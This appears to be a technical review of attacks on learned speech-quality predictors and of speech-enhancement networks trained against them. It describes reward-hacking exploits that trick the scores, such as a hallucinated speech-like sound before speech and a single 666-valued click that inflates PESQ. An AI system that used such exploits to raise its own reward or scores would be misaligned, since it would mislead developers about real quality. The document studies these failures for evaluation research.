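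Fourteen people then rated ten samples from each of eight conditions on the usual five-point scale. Each space appears twice, first with a heavier penalty and then with a lighter one. The UTMOS and PESQ values differ slightly from those above.

| Condition | UTMOS | PESQ | Listeners' rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.30 | 4.50 | 4.46 ± 0.12 |
| Random noise, amplitude 0.01 | 2.51 | 1.32 | 2.01 ± 0.17 |
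| Waveform, λ = 10⁷ | 3.12 | 3.58 | 3.61 ± 0.12 |
| Waveform, λ = 10⁶ | 1.50 | 2.35 | 2.69 ± 0.12 |
| HiFi-GAN, λ = 10⁵ | 2.16 | 2.34 | 2.24 ± 0.14 |
| HiFi-GAN, λ = 10⁴ | 1.35 | 2.19 | 1.96 ± 0.13 |
| EnCodec, λ = 10⁶ | 2.01 | 3.41 | 3.50 ± 0.16 |
| EnCodec, λ = 10⁵ | 1.36 | 3.21 | 3.11 ± 0.14 |

Listeners rated every attacked version clearly below the originals, so none of the attacks preserved quality. The EnCodec attack still exposed a large error in UTMOS, whose score fell much further than the listeners' rating. At the lighter penalty, UTMOS fell by 2.94 points and the listeners' rating by 1.35. At the heavier penalty, they fell by 2.29 and 0.96. UTMOS gave speech that listeners considered fair to good a score that normally means poor or bad.

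The lighter waveform attack also lowered the score too much, by 2.80 points, while the listeners' rating fell by 1.77. The HiFi-GAN attack at the heavier penalty failed, because UTMOS scored those samples accurately, at 2.16 against the listeners' 2.24. Judged by the listeners' ratings, the waveform attack worked better than the HiFi-GAN attack, although the gap of 0.93 in the first table makes the HiFi-GAN attack look slightly better.

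These ratings are also evidence against the idea that HiFi-GAN turns almost any spectrogram into clean speech. Listeners rated its attacked samples about as low as the recordings with random noise. The output may have been free of hiss but badly garbled. Either way, training the decoder on clean speech did not protect the quality, and the decoder with broader training did better.

PESQ correlated with listeners' ratings at 0.90 across samples and 0.96 across the eight conditions, and Huang and Toda take this as justification for using it as a proxy. The correlations do justify this for the quality-preserving attack, but the listening test contained no score-preserving samples. In those samples, the search had moved the speech as far from the original as the score penalty allowed, and PESQ may be unreliable for such speech even if it ranks moderately damaged speech correctly.

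### How much damage the codec does by itself

Passing a recording through a vocoder or codec can degrade it even without an attack, and Huang and Toda do not report results for unattacked recordings passed through either network. For HiFi-GAN, this omission matters little to the listening test. Oh and colleagues' listeners barely noticed the vocoder's effect, while Huang and Toda's listeners rated the attacked versions more than two points below the originals, so nearly all of that drop must come from the attack.

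EnCodec is harder to judge. *GS-Codec* (Aluf, Canfi and Nachmani, 2026) tested the codec without an attack, at 6 kilobits per second, on 1,237 recordings from the same part of LibriSpeech, and reported an average UTMOS score of 3.09. In a small listening test on ten recordings, volunteers rated EnCodec's output 1.36 points below natural speech, with a confidence interval from 0.92 to 1.78. Huang and Toda's listeners took off almost the same amount, 1.35 points, for the stronger EnCodec attack.

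Given this near-match, the codec alone could account for the whole loss of quality if the search started from latents that the codebooks had already compressed to this rate. The perturbation would then have lowered the UTMOS score from about 3.1 to 1.4 without making the speech sound any worse, which would make it a nearly perfect quality-preserving attack.

But the starting latents may not have gone through that compression. When Alavi and Williamson ran unattacked speech through EnCodec without the codebook step, the UTMOS score fell by only 0.07. If Huang and Toda started from such latents, the codec did almost no harm, and the attack caused both the large fall in the score and the smaller fall in quality.

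The second reading fits the PESQ values better. PESQ was 3.41 after the gentler EnCodec attack. For the unattacked 6-kilobit codec, Aluf and colleagues found about 3.1 with the narrowband version of PESQ, and they cite 2.72 for the wideband version on LibriTTS. An attack that moves the audio away from its starting point is unlikely to raise PESQ, so the audio probably started out better than a 6-kilobit round trip would leave it. A ninth condition in the listening test, with EnCodec's output before the attack, would have shown which reading is correct.

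### What this says about speech generators

Huang and Toda conclude that UTMOS may be particularly unreliable as an optimisation target or reward, because its score can stay high while the speech gets much worse. They don't think this rules out using it to evaluate finished systems, but they advise caution if developers optimised those systems against it, even indirectly.

Huang and Toda's experiment differs greatly from training a generator, which starts with flawed speech. Their recordings already averaged about 4.3 on UTMOS, which left little room to raise the score. They left attacks on low-quality recordings for future work, partly because a recording can be bad in many ways, including background noise, transmission errors and synthesis artefacts. Ochiai and colleagues did start from imperfect speech, but they altered only the waveform, so their result doesn't show what a search through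 a decoder would find.

The study also tests only one predictor, UTMOS, which was trained on ratings of synthetic voices. Speech overlaid with carefully arranged white noise is very different from anything in that training set. DNSMOS and NISQA were trained on noisy recordings and might be harder to fool with such audio, or might fail on other kinds of audio instead. Huang and Toda plan to test predictors of this kind.

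The decoder determines how closely the search resembles a real generator. Many text-to-speech systems built on EnCodec choose entries from its codebooks, so they can only give the decoder sums of those entries. Huang and Toda's search could move the latents anywhere, so some of the latents it found may lie between the combinations that such a system can produce, and rounding them to the nearest entries might undo the exploit. Systems that predict a mel spectrogram and pass it to HiFi-GAN are not restricted to a fixed set of values, and the score-preserving search also succeeded on mel spectrograms.

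## Measuring how easily each predictor is exploited

### Why published attack figures can't be compared

The attacks on DNSMOS, SSL-MOS and UTMOS don't show which predictor is easiest to exploit, because each experiment measured something different. Definitions of success vary even more among attacks that don't directly alter the signal. In *EventTrojan*, Ren, Shen and colleagues (2023) tampered with a predictor's training ratings and counted an attack as successful if the prediction was within 0.5 MOS of their target score.

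| Experiment | Predictor | Limit on the change | Intended effect on the score | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | DNSMOS | 0.03 per sample | up or down, towards a distant target | any change in the prediction |
| Alavi and Williamson, PGD | SSL-MOS | 0.002 per sample | up | a rise above 0.3, with an independent measure worse |
| Huang and Toda | UTMOS | none | unchanged, or down | no threshold |
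| Ren and colleagues | NISQA, SSL-MOS | not applicable (altered training data) | towards a target | within 0.5 of the target |

Suppose an attack aims for a score of 5 and raises a recording's score from 3.0 to 3.4. The attack succeeds under Lin and colleagues' definition. It also succeeds under Alavi and Williamson's, provided that some other measure of the speech got worse. It fails under Ren and colleagues' definition because the score is still 1.6 short of the target. Ren and colleagues call such thresholds highly subjective and add that a threshold chosen for one task does not suit another.

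The success rate also depends on the starting recordings. A clip that already scores 4.8 on a scale from 1 to 5 can rise by only 0.2 points but can fall by 3.8. A high success rate may therefore result from a generous limit on the size of the perturbation, a loose definition of success or a convenient choice of clips, without showing that the predictor is easy to exploit.

A fair comparison needs the same attacker, recordings and definition of success for every predictor. Alavi and Williamson set up such a comparison in October 2026 and released their code, preregistration (a plan filed in advance) and run outputs.

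### An attacker that learns from scores alone

Their attacker is a small neural network, known as a policy, that learns by trial and error:

1. EnCodec's encoder turns a recording into latent vectors.
2. The policy proposes a shift to those vectors. The size of the shift is fixed in advance, so the policy can learn only where to direct it.
3. EnCodec's decoder turns the shifted vectors back into audio.
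4. The predictor scores the audio.
5. A training rule makes the shifts that scored well more likely in future.

The policy has no access to the predictor's gradients, so this is a black-box attack, and the same attacker works on any predictor that returns a score. A speech generator that learns from predicted quality works similarly, since it also tries different outputs and receives only their scores.

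The training rule is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for teaching a language model to solve mathematics problems. Reinforcement learning needs a baseline, because a reward of 3.4 is good news only if the usual reward is lower. The older method, PPO, trains a second network to predict the usual reward, and that network is often about as large as the one being trained. GRPO does without it. The policy makes several attempts at the same problem, and their average reward serves as the baseline. The advantage of attempt i, which determines how strongly training encourages or discourages it, is

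advantageᵢ = (rewardᵢ − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose the policy tries four shifts on one recording, and they raise the score by 0.05, 0.10, 0.40 and 0.05. The average is 0.15 and the standard deviation is about 0.146, so the advantages are −0.69, −0.34, +1.71 and −0.69. Training makes the third shift more likely and the others less likely, even though they also raised the score. The policy then samples a new group and the process repeats.

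The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that practitioners often run GRPO with many more samples per prompt than other methods, because an attempt's advantage depends entirely on how it compares with the others in its group. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers to each question. With a small group, one lucky shift can dominate the baseline. If all the shifts in a group score nearly the same, dividing by the tiny standard deviation exaggerates trivial differences.

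### The two conditions for a hack

Alavi and Williamson use the same two conditions for a hack as in their PGD experiment, but measure the rise in the score from a different starting point:

- the predicted score is more than 0.3 above the score of the codec round trip, meaning the same recording encoded and decoded with no shift
- at least one independent measure worsens by more than a set margin.

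A shift is suspicious if it raises the predictor's score while the other measure shows that the speech got worse. Both signs are needed because a higher score alone might reflect a real improvement, and a reliable predictor would give damaged speech a lower score.

The 0.3 threshold is a convention. The success rate would include a cluster of gains at 0.31 but exclude one at 0.29, so the average gain is worth reading alongside it.

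### The codec changes the score by itself

Earlier measurements of this kind usually compared the attacked audio with the raw input. That comparison is misleading when the attack passes through a codec, because encoding and decoding can change the score before any attack takes place. Write R for the score of the raw recording, C for the score after an unperturbed round trip, and A for the score after the attack. Then

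A − R = (A − C) + (C − R)

The first bracket is the effect of the attack and the second is the codec's own offset. Alavi and Williamson keep only the first.

The offset can be large. For one version of a predictor retrained to resist attacks, the round trip through the codec alone added 0.95 points. A recording that scores 3.00 would then score 3.95 even if the attacker changed nothing, and a comparison with the raw input would show a gain of more than three times the 0.3 threshold. If an attacker then added another 0.10, the raw comparison would show a gain of 1.05 and the corrected comparison a gain of 0.10.

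Comparing against the raw input can also understate the attacker's gain. If the round trip lowers a score from 3.0 to 2.7 and the attack then raises it to 3.2, the attacker has gained 0.5, but the raw comparison shows only 0.2 and the hack is not counted. For one defence that Alavi and Williamson examined, the correction cut the measured success rate from 0.31 to 0.08, so the raw comparison would have made that defence look far weaker than it was.

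The offset is a problem only when people interpret the results. It does not affect the attacker's training, because every shift that the policy tries on a recording carries the same offset, and subtracting the group average removes it.

The correction removes score gains caused by the codec alone, but those gains still matter to people who use these predictors. If a round trip through the codec adds 0.95 points and listeners hear no improvement, the predictor is wrong. Anyone who used it to compare a system that generates speech through the codec with one that doesn't would give the first system an unearned advantage. The corrected rate measures only how much an attacker can add beyond the codec's own effect.

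### Results for the four predictors

Alavi and Williamson tested the four predictors on recordings from BVCC, the listening test of synthetic voices. The worst rate is the highest rate that any of several separately trained attackers achieved.

| Predictor | Mean success rate | Worst success rate | Mean gain in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| NISQA | 0.896 | 0.916 | +0.954 |
| SSL-MOS | 0.205 | 0.252 | +0.191 |
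| DNSMOS | 0.136 | 0.200 | +0.124 |
| UTMOS | 0.057 | 0.076 | +0.144 |

NISQA was by far the easiest predictor to exploit. The attackers hacked it on about nine recordings in ten and raised its score by almost one point on average, five times their gain against any other predictor.

The order of the other three depends on the column. UTMOS has the lowest success rate, but DNSMOS has the smallest average gain. One possible reason is that gains on DNSMOS varied more between recordings, so more of them cleared 0.3. Another is that the recordings on which UTMOS rose most were less likely to fail an independent measure. The summary figures fit either explanation. The table does not prove that UTMOS is the hardest of the four to push upwards.

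Ochiai and colleagues' attack on four predictors at once separately supports the result on NISQA. Its gentler setting raised one system's NISQA score by 1.31 points, compared with 0.49 for DNSMOS and 0.14 for UTMOS. The optimiser could raise any of the four scores, and most of the gain was in NISQA. The attack used gradients, worked on the waveform and started from different recordings, so the agreement is not due to the codec or to BVCC. However, it doesn't reproduce the order of the remaining predictors, since DNSMOS rose about 3.5 times as much as UTMOS.

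### An anomaly in the correction

The codec round trip raises NISQA's score by 0.14 on average. The raw comparison counts this increase as part of the attacker's gain, so it should find more hacks than the corrected comparison, but it finds fewer (a rate of 0.839 against 0.896). For DNSMOS, the correction instead lowers the rate from 0.183 to 0.136. Alavi and Williamson give no reason for the difference.

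The figures may be correct, because an average offset of +0.14 could include large offsets in both directions. When the round trip lowers a recording's score by 0.5, the raw comparison understates the attacker's gain by the same amount, so a real gain of 0.7 appears as 0.2.

A rough calculation shows how much the offset would have to vary between recordings. Suppose the gains follow a bell curve, the second condition is always met, and the offset is unrelated to the attacker's gain. A mean gain of 0.954 with 89.6% of recordings above 0.3 then implies a standard deviation of about 0.52. Under the raw comparison, the mean gain rises to 1.094 but only 83.9% of recordings clear the threshold, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.80. An offset with a standard deviation of about 0.6 would account for the whole difference. That is a lot of variation, though perhaps not surprising for a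 predictor that small shifts in the latents can move by a point. The offsets for individual recordings would show whether they vary this much.

Whatever its cause, the anomaly doesn't change the main finding, because by both methods NISQA's rate is above 80% and DNSMOS's is at most 20%.

### Why one attacker isn't enough

Alavi and Williamson trained five attackers that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines a network's starting weights and the order of its random choices. They trained them against a version of SSL-MOS that they had retrained three times to resist attack, and the success rates ranged from 0.00 to 0.38. Against the version before any retraining, the rates ranged from 0.00 to 0.261.

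The defence stopped the least successful attacker on every recording but failed against the most successful one on more than a third of them. Someone who had trained only one of these attackers would have had no sign that their result was misleading.

This kind of spread is unsurprising with GRPO, because the policy can reinforce only the shifts it tries. Some shifts in any group are above average, so if the policy starts in an unpromising region, GRPO still reinforces mediocre shifts, and the policy may never find the direction that works. A success rate of zero therefore means only that this attacker found no exploit, and the predictor may still have one.

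For a claim about safety, the highest rate is therefore more informative than the mean. But even the highest rate can understate how often an attacker would succeed, as Goodfellow (2018) pointed out for attacks on classifiers in *New CleverHans Feature*. If there are two test examples and two attacks, and each attack succeeds on a different example, the highest reported success rate is 50%. An attacker who tries both attacks on each example and keeps whichever works succeeds on both.

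The same arithmetic applies to Alavi and Williamson's figures. With five attackers per predictor, the share of recordings that at least one attacker can hack is at least the highest individual rate and at most the sum of the five rates, which is five times their mean.

| Predictor | Lowest possible combined rate | Highest possible combined rate |
|---|---|---|
| NISQA | 92% | 100% |
| SSL-MOS | 25% | 100% |
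| DNSMOS | 20% | 68% |
| UTMOS | 8% | 29% |

The true figure is near the bottom of the range if the attackers all hack the same few recordings, and near the top if they hack different ones. The range for UTMOS overlaps those for DNSMOS and SSL-MOS, so the combined rates might rank these three predictors in a different order. NISQA would still be the weakest unless SSL-MOS were near the top of its range.

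How much this matters depends on how the predictor is used. A competition entrant can run five attackers on each file and submit the best result. A speech generator in training is a single policy, so the rates for single attackers are a better guide in that case.

### How strong the attack was

The low rates for three of the predictors come from a mild attack. The shift has a fixed size, the attacker sees only scores, and all the attackers use the same method. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, warns that attacks often fail because someone made a correctable mistake in applying them. It recommends plotting the success rate against the size of the change, until the attack always succeeds. A fixed shift gives only one point on that curve. The predictors' curves might cross, in which case the predictor that looks safest at this size might not be the safest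 at twice the size.

The guide also advises against running many nearly identical attacks in place of different ones. Running one method with five seeds shows how much its results depend on chance, but not what another method would do.

PGD on the waveform raised SSL-MOS by more than 0.3 on 99.9% of utterances, while the codec attackers averaged a success rate of about 21%. The second condition may partly explain this gap, because waveform attacks meet it almost automatically. Attacks on DNSMOS had a success rate of only 14% in the benchmark, but with gradients and a larger allowance, Lin and colleagues raised one noisy recording's overall score from 1.83 to 4.69. The 14% rate is therefore not good evidence that DNSMOS is safe to optimise against.

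Image research suggests that the ranking itself could change with the method. Antsiferova, Abud and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing the Robustness of Modern No-Reference Image- and Video-Quality Metrics*, ran nine attacks against 15 quality metrics. One family of attacks adds the same fixed pattern to every image, and another computes a new change for each image in many small gradient steps. They measured how far each attack shifted a metric's scores upwards, with lower figures meaning greater resistance:

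| Metric | Fixed pattern (optimised) | Many small steps (I-FGSM) |
|---|---|---|
| MANIQA | −0.390 | 1.403 |
| CLIP-IQA | 0.632 | 0.836 |
| FPR | 1.705 | 3.344 |

Of the 15 metrics, MANIQA was the most resistant to the fixed pattern and CLIP-IQA to the small steps. FPR did worst against both attacks and was the least stable metric overall. Very weak metrics tended to be weak against both attacks, while the order among the better ones depended on the attack. The speech results look similar so far, except that NISQA, rather than FPR, does worst.

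Before comparing metrics, Antsiferova and colleagues also rescaled the scores so that each metric's values before the attack ran from 0 to 1, and then mapped the distributions onto a common shape. In the speech benchmark, Alavi and Williamson apply the same threshold of 0.3 points to all four predictors without rescaling. If one predictor's scores for the BVCC recordings span three points and another's span one and a half, a rise of 0.3 moves a recording twice as far up the second predictor's rankings. Some of the gap between NISQA and the other predictors may reflect such differences in range, although a wider scale alone could hardly explain a success rate of 90%.

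The choice of recordings may also have favored some predictors. SSL-MOS and UTMOS were both trained on BVCC ratings, so the benchmark tested them on the kind of speech most familiar from their training. NISQA and DNSMOS were trained mostly on other kinds of speech, so the benchmark can't separate a general weakness in NISQA from unfamiliarity with synthetic voices. Unfamiliarity can't fully explain the results, since DNSMOS was also tested on unfamiliar speech, yet attacks succeeded less often on it than on SSL-MOS. Repeating the benchmark on noisy phone calls would be a useful check, and UTMOS might well look less robust there.

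### Whether the hacks sound worse

Alavi and Williamson held no listening test, so they rely entirely on the second condition to show that the speech did not improve. That condition is easy to meet because only one measure has to worsen, and only by a small margin.

Using several measures makes the condition easier to meet by accident. If four independent measures each had a 20% chance of crossing their margin for reasons unrelated to quality, at least one would do so 59% of the time. Real measures are correlated, so the true figure would be lower, but adding a measure can raise the number of hacks and never lower it.

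BVCC's synthetic voices have no clean originals, so a measure that compares two signals has to use the flawed recording, or a decoded copy of it, as the reference. An edit that removed a metallic buzz would improve the speech but lower the SI-SDR. If the predictor correctly raised its score, the protocol would count the edit as a hack.

Real improvements probably account for few of the hacks on NISQA. A small shift in the latents is unlikely to improve nine recordings out of ten, let alone by about a point each. Ochiai and colleagues' listeners heard no benefit from larger gains on NISQA, although their recordings were different. For UTMOS, the success rate is about 6%, so a few real improvements would make up a much larger share of the hacks. A listening test could focus on the UTMOS hacks and would need only the recordings that met both conditions.

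Under this protocol, it is safest to describe a hack as a rise in the predicted score that at least one other measure contradicts. This shows that the predictor's score is easy to push up, but not how bad the resulting speech sounds.

### Why UTMOS does well here and badly elsewhere

Attacks on UTMOS had the lowest success rate in the benchmark, yet Huang and Toda found that it gave high scores to badly damaged speech. The results are compatible because Alavi and Williamson tested whether a small change can raise the score, while Huang and Toda used a score-preserving attack to test whether speech can get much worse without the score changing.

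If a predictor gave every recording a 3.5, no attacker could raise its score, so the attack success rate in the benchmark would be zero, the best possible result. But a score-preserving attack would succeed on every recording, because any amount of damage would leave the score at 3.5. A predictor can therefore resist score-raising attacks either because it predicts quality accurately or because it is insensitive to changes in the recording, and the benchmark's success rate does not distinguish between the two. UTMOS is far from constant, since random noise lowers its score, but it might be insensitive to particular changes that a search can find.

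The attackers also had very different resources. Huang and Toda had access to UTMOS's gradients and set no limit on the size of the change. In one score-preserving waveform search, they brought the UTMOS score of a noise-covered recording back up from a very low value while the noise remained. A strong attacker can therefore raise UTMOS by a large amount, at least on one recording, whereas the 6% rate describes what a weak attacker achieved with a small shift.

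In a training reward, what the benchmark tests matters most at the start, when the generator's speech is mediocre and its score has plenty of room to rise. Later, when most outputs already score highly, insensitivity is the greater worry because the generator could drift towards worse speech without losing any reward. A predictor would have to pass both tests to be a safe choice, and no published benchmark has yet tested all four predictors for insensitivity.

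## Speech systems trained through a learned quality score

A speech enhancement network removes noise from recordings. By 2019, some developers were training these networks to raise a predicted quality score. This training uses the same gradients as a white-box attack, so the network can learn to exploit the predictor even if nobody intends it to.

### The same gradient, one stage further back

Let G be the enhancement network, w one of its weights, n a noisy recording and G(n) the enhanced output. A second network scores the output, and its own weights stay frozen. As before, gᵢ is the gradient of the score at sample i of the audio. The effect of the weight on the score is then

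g₁ × (effect of w on sample 1) + g₂ × (effect of w on sample 2) + …

An attacker computes the gradients of the predicted quality score with respect to the audio samples, g₁, g₂ and so on, and uses them to change the samples. Training computes the same gradients but propagates them back through the speech system to change its weights. Ochiai and colleagues changed the samples of finished audio, and their listeners heard no benefit. In both methods, the calculation is the same whether a change improves the speech or only exploits the predictor.

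The main difference is that an attacker makes a new perturbation for each recording, whereas a generator processes every recording with the same weights. Training therefore favours changes that raise the average score over thousands of recordings, such as adding a sound that the quality network rates highly in almost any recording. Changes that depend on the exact samples of one clip are of little use. Once the generator has learned to add such a sound, it can do so without further access to the quality network.

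### Quality-Net

Fu, Liao and Tsao (2019), in *Learning with Learned Loss Function*, wanted to train an enhancement network to raise PESQ. Because PESQ is not fully differentiable, they first trained a convolutional network, Quality-Net, to imitate it. Quality-Net took both the degraded recording and its clean original as input, and it learned from PESQ scores rather than listeners' ratings. The method was therefore a precursor to training on reference-free predictors.

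They then froze Quality-Net and placed it after an enhancement network that had already been trained in the ordinary way, to match clean speech. The enhancement network outputs a mask, a grid of numbers between 0 and 1 that turns down parts of the noisy spectrogram. With PESQ rescaled so that its maximum is 1, training minimises the sum over all recordings of

(1 − Q(masked noisy spectrogram, clean spectrogram))²

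where Q is Quality-Net's score. On the TIMIT speech collection, this raised the average true PESQ from 2.467 to 2.569, a gain of 0.10. On Voice Bank, another collection, PESQ rose by 0.184, from 2.529 to 2.713. Intelligibility, measured by a forerunner of ESTOI, barely changed. Fifteen listeners compared 20 pairs of recordings and significantly preferred the new system to the one trained only to match clean speech (p = 0.00027).

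The gains came within the first few updates. When Fu and colleagues continued training, the predicted score kept rising but the true PESQ fell. They attributed the drop to the updated generator producing speech unlike anything in Quality-Net's training data, and compared the result to an adversarial example. They could detect the decline and stop before it only because they could compute the true PESQ.

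They had also constrained Quality-Net to be smooth, so that its scores for two spectrograms could differ by no more than the straight-line distance between them. In preliminary experiments this gave higher PESQ, but it did not prevent the decline. The limit can still allow a large change in the score, because small changes add up across a spectrogram much as they do across a waveform. Three seconds of speech might give 50,000 magnitudes. Changing each by 0.01 moves the spectrogram a distance of 0.01 × √50,000, or about 2.2, which is roughly twice the range of the score.

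### Retraining the quality network as the generator changes

*MetricGAN* (Fu, Liao and colleagues, 2019) dealt with the problem by training the two networks in turn. The name comes from generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator learns to produce data that a second network, the discriminator, can't tell from real data. An ordinary discriminator learns to output 1 for real data and 0 for generated data, but MetricGAN's learns to output the PESQ score.

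Write D for the discriminator's score, P for the true PESQ rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and y for the clean original. Averaged over the training recordings, the discriminator minimises

(D(y, y) − 1)² + (D(G(n), y) − P(G(n), y))²

and the generator minimises

(D(G(n), y) − s)²

where s is the desired score, normally 1. Each round of training has three steps: the generator enhances some recordings, the discriminator learns their true PESQ scores, and the generator then follows the discriminator's gradient.

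If the generator happens to produce an artefact that the discriminator scores at 0.9 and PESQ scores at 0.5, the second term of the discriminator's loss is 0.16, and the next update lowers the discriminator's score for the artefact. The generator then gains less from producing it and gradually stops. The discriminator is accurate only on audio similar to what it was trained on, but retraining keeps adding audio like the generator's latest output.

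On TIMIT, the generator trained with MetricGAN had an average PESQ of 2.133, compared with 2.033 for the same generator trained to match an ideal mask. Listeners preferred the MetricGAN version. Direct training with PESQ also worked with an untrained generator, whereas the Quality-Net experiment had needed one that was already trained.

A discriminator trained only on the latest output can forget how to score earlier output. *MetricGAN+* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2021) therefore mixed in recordings from previous rounds. Including a random 20% of the stored recordings raised PESQ on Voice Bank recordings from 2.82 to 3.05, and a change to the mask raised it to 3.15. *MetricGAN+/-* (Close, Hain and Goetze, 2022) added a "de-generator", a network that supplies the discriminator with audio covering a wider range of scores, and reported an increase from 3.05 to 3.22. *QC-GAN* (2026) trains a more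 compact generator in the same way.

### When the truth is a human rating

MetricGAN's correction works because a computer can calculate PESQ for every new output. If the target is listeners' opinion instead, every round needs a listening test. One later system in this family processed 300 training recordings in each of 200 rounds, producing 60,000 enhanced recordings. That is about twice as many recordings as the three-score version of DNSMOS was trained on. Collecting five ratings for each would require 300,000 ratings, and training would have to pause 200 times for listening tests.

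Developers have instead used DNSMOS in place of the listeners. Let D be the discriminator's score for a recording, M the DNSMOS score and H the average rating that listeners would give. The discriminator's error is

D − H = (D − M) + (M − H)

Retraining the discriminator shrinks the first bracket, the gap between its scores and DNSMOS's, because DNSMOS can score every new output. It doesn't change the second bracket, which is DNSMOS's own error. A generator can therefore still raise its reward by enlarging that error, and a discriminator that matches DNSMOS more closely makes the error easier to find.

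Fu, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *MetricGAN-U*, trained a generator towards DNSMOS using only noisy recordings, with no clean speech at all. They could get DNSMOS scores only through an online service, so they trained a discriminator to imitate it. They reported results from two points in the training:

| Audio | PESQ | DNSMOS | Listeners' rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy input | 1.97 | 3.048 | 3.083 |
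| Training stopped when PESQ peaked | 2.45 | 2.891 | not tested |
| Full training (600 rounds) | 2.13 | 3.151 | 3.556 |

Between the PESQ peak and the end of training, DNSMOS rose by 0.26 and PESQ fell by 0.32. This resembles the Quality-Net result, but here it is less clear which score was right. The fifteen listeners rated the fully trained system almost half a point above the noisy input, so training towards DNSMOS did improve the speech. They did not hear the version from the PESQ peak, so the test can't show whether the later training made the speech better or worse.

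### The highest DNSMOS score and the lowest rating

A clearer failure came from the UDASE task of the 2023 CHiME-7 challenge, which asked entrants to clean up recordings of real conversations. *Objective and subjective evaluation of speech enhancement methods in the UDASE task* (Leglaive, Fraticelli and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. A University of Sheffield team had trained a MetricGAN-type system to score well on DNSMOS. The system got the highest overall DNSMOS score of any entry, 3.56, compared with 2.84 for the unprocessed recordings. But in a listening test with 32 participants, it came last of the four systems tested, and listeners rated its output significantly below the unprocessed recordings.

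Results on a second test set, made by mixing clean speech with noise, had already cast doubt on DNSMOS scores. DNSMOS rated the speech in the Sheffield system's output at 3.96 and the clean originals at 3.41. The originals were volunteers' recordings and weren't perfect, but an enhancement system is unlikely to improve on them by half a point. Leglaive and colleagues also tested DNSMOS on pure white noise, which contains no speech. The noise scored 2.86 for speech quality and 2.22 overall, so DNSMOS can score audio far too highly when it differs greatly from the training data.

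The winning entry also used a MetricGAN-type discriminator that approximated PESQ or DNSMOS, as one part of a larger system. Its overall DNSMOS score was only 3.07, but it was the only system tested that listeners rated significantly above the unprocessed recordings. So including a learned quality score in the training objective doesn't always harm the result.

After the challenge, Close, Ravenscroft and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-CMGAN+/+*, trained four versions of the Sheffield system to raise different combinations of scores. The version trained on all three DNSMOS scores raised the overall score from 2.84 to 3.42. On the mixed test set, its SI-SDR was 3.36 dB, compared with 6.59 dB for the untreated noisy recordings, even though its training objective also rewarded high SI-SDR. Only the version trained without the DNSMOS speech score had a higher SI-SDR than the untreated recordings,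 at 6.95 dB. Listeners did not rate these versions, but Close and colleagues took the drop in SI-SDR as a sign of significant distortion.

### A speech-like sound in the silence

To see what such a generator learns, Close, Hain and Goetze (2024), in *Hallucination in Perceptual Metric-Driven Speech Enhancement Networks*, went back to a frozen predictor. They trained their own reference-free network on human ratings from three datasets. On NISQA's test sets its average correlation with listeners was 0.91, compared with 0.82 for NISQA itself, so by the usual standard it was a better predictor. They then trained enhancement networks to minimise

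α × (spectral distance from the clean original) + (1 − α) × (1 − predicted score)²

With α = 1, the predictor plays no part. With α = 0, only the predicted score counts. Multiplying the predictor's scores by five puts them on the usual MOS scale:

| Audio | Predicted MOS | PESQ | SI-SDR (dB) | Listeners' overall rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy input | 2.90 | 1.97 | 8.44 | 3.67 |
| α = 1 | 3.25 | 2.99 | 19.82 | 4.42 |
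| α = 0.9 | 3.40 | 2.93 | 19.70 | 4.25 |
| α = 0.5 | 3.85 | 2.65 | 19.43 | 3.63 |
| α = 0.1 | 3.80 | 2.37 | 17.72 | 3.94 |
| α = 0 | 4.40 | 1.43 | −29.68 | not tested |

The predictor gave clean speech only 3.35, so four of the five networks scored higher than the recordings they were supposed to recover. The network trained on the predicted score alone had the highest predicted quality, but its output was meaningless sound unlike the input. Giving even a small weight to matching the clean original prevented this collapse, but it did not stop the networks from exploiting the predictor.

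The exploit was an audible, speech-like sound that the generators inserted in the first half second of a recording, usually before anyone speaks. The sound was in neither the noise nor the clean original. It took the same form across generators and grew more prominent as the predictor's influence increased. Close and colleagues call it a hallucination. They think that the predictor had learned to give high scores to recordings containing such a sound, and that the generators learned to supply it. The short gap at the start of most training recordings would explain its position. Using the same weights for every recording favours this kind of exploit, because one sound works in many recordings.

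Listeners apparently treated the sound as background noise. Between α = 1 and α = 0.5, their rating of the background fell from 4.67 to 3.58, while their rating of the speech fell only from 4.50 to 4.06. The test had only 16 listeners and three recordings per condition, which may be why α = 0.1 did better than α = 0.5.

This artefact has some similarity to the Sheffield result, but it did not generally raise DNSMOS. The overall DNSMOS score was 3.86 at α = 1 and 3.75 at α = 0.1. At α = 0.9 it rose slightly to 3.95, above the 3.88 for clean speech. Close and colleagues point out that the clean recordings contain breathing sounds, which the networks remove. DNSMOS also gave the meaningless output at α = 0 an overall score of 2.42, which they consider much too high. The study documents an artefact that exploits one predictor, as well as errors in DNSMOS, but it doesn't identify the sounds that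 caused the Sheffield entry's high DNSMOS score.

### PESQ has the same weakness

A generator can also exploit PESQ, a hand-designed formula that compares speech with a clean original, so these failures are not limited to neural judges or to scoring without a reference. In *The PESQetarian*, de Oliveira, Welker and colleagues (2024) trained an enhancement network solely to raise a differentiable version of PESQ. On the Voice Bank test recordings, it reached a true PESQ of 3.82, high enough to count as state of the art, compared with 1.97 for the noisy input.

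The output contained high-pitched artefacts, and ten audio experts rated it worse than the noisy input. Scores on other measures also dropped, with DNSMOS falling from 2.69 to 2.06 and POLQA, the official successor to PESQ, falling from 3.11 to 1.46.

de Oliveira and colleagues then trained a second network to raise PESQ while making SI-SDR as bad as possible, in order to expose PESQ's blind spots. It learned to put an extremely loud click at the start of each recording. They found that the click alone was enough. Replacing the first sample of every noisy recording with the number 666, and changing nothing else, raised the average PESQ to 3.46. In June 2024, that would have placed fourth on a public leaderboard for the task.

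The click exploits two steps in the calculation:

1. PESQ first adjusts both recordings to the same level, and it measures the level by adding up the squares of the samples. If ordinary samples lie between −1 and 1, three seconds of speech might add up to about 120, whereas the click alone adds 666², or about 444,000. PESQ would then turn the whole recording down by a factor of about 60, and it severely underestimates the disturbance that remains.
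2. PESQ next cuts the recording into short overlapping windows and fades each one in from zero. The click is the very first sample, so PESQ multiplies it by zero. It has distorted the level but never counts as a defect.

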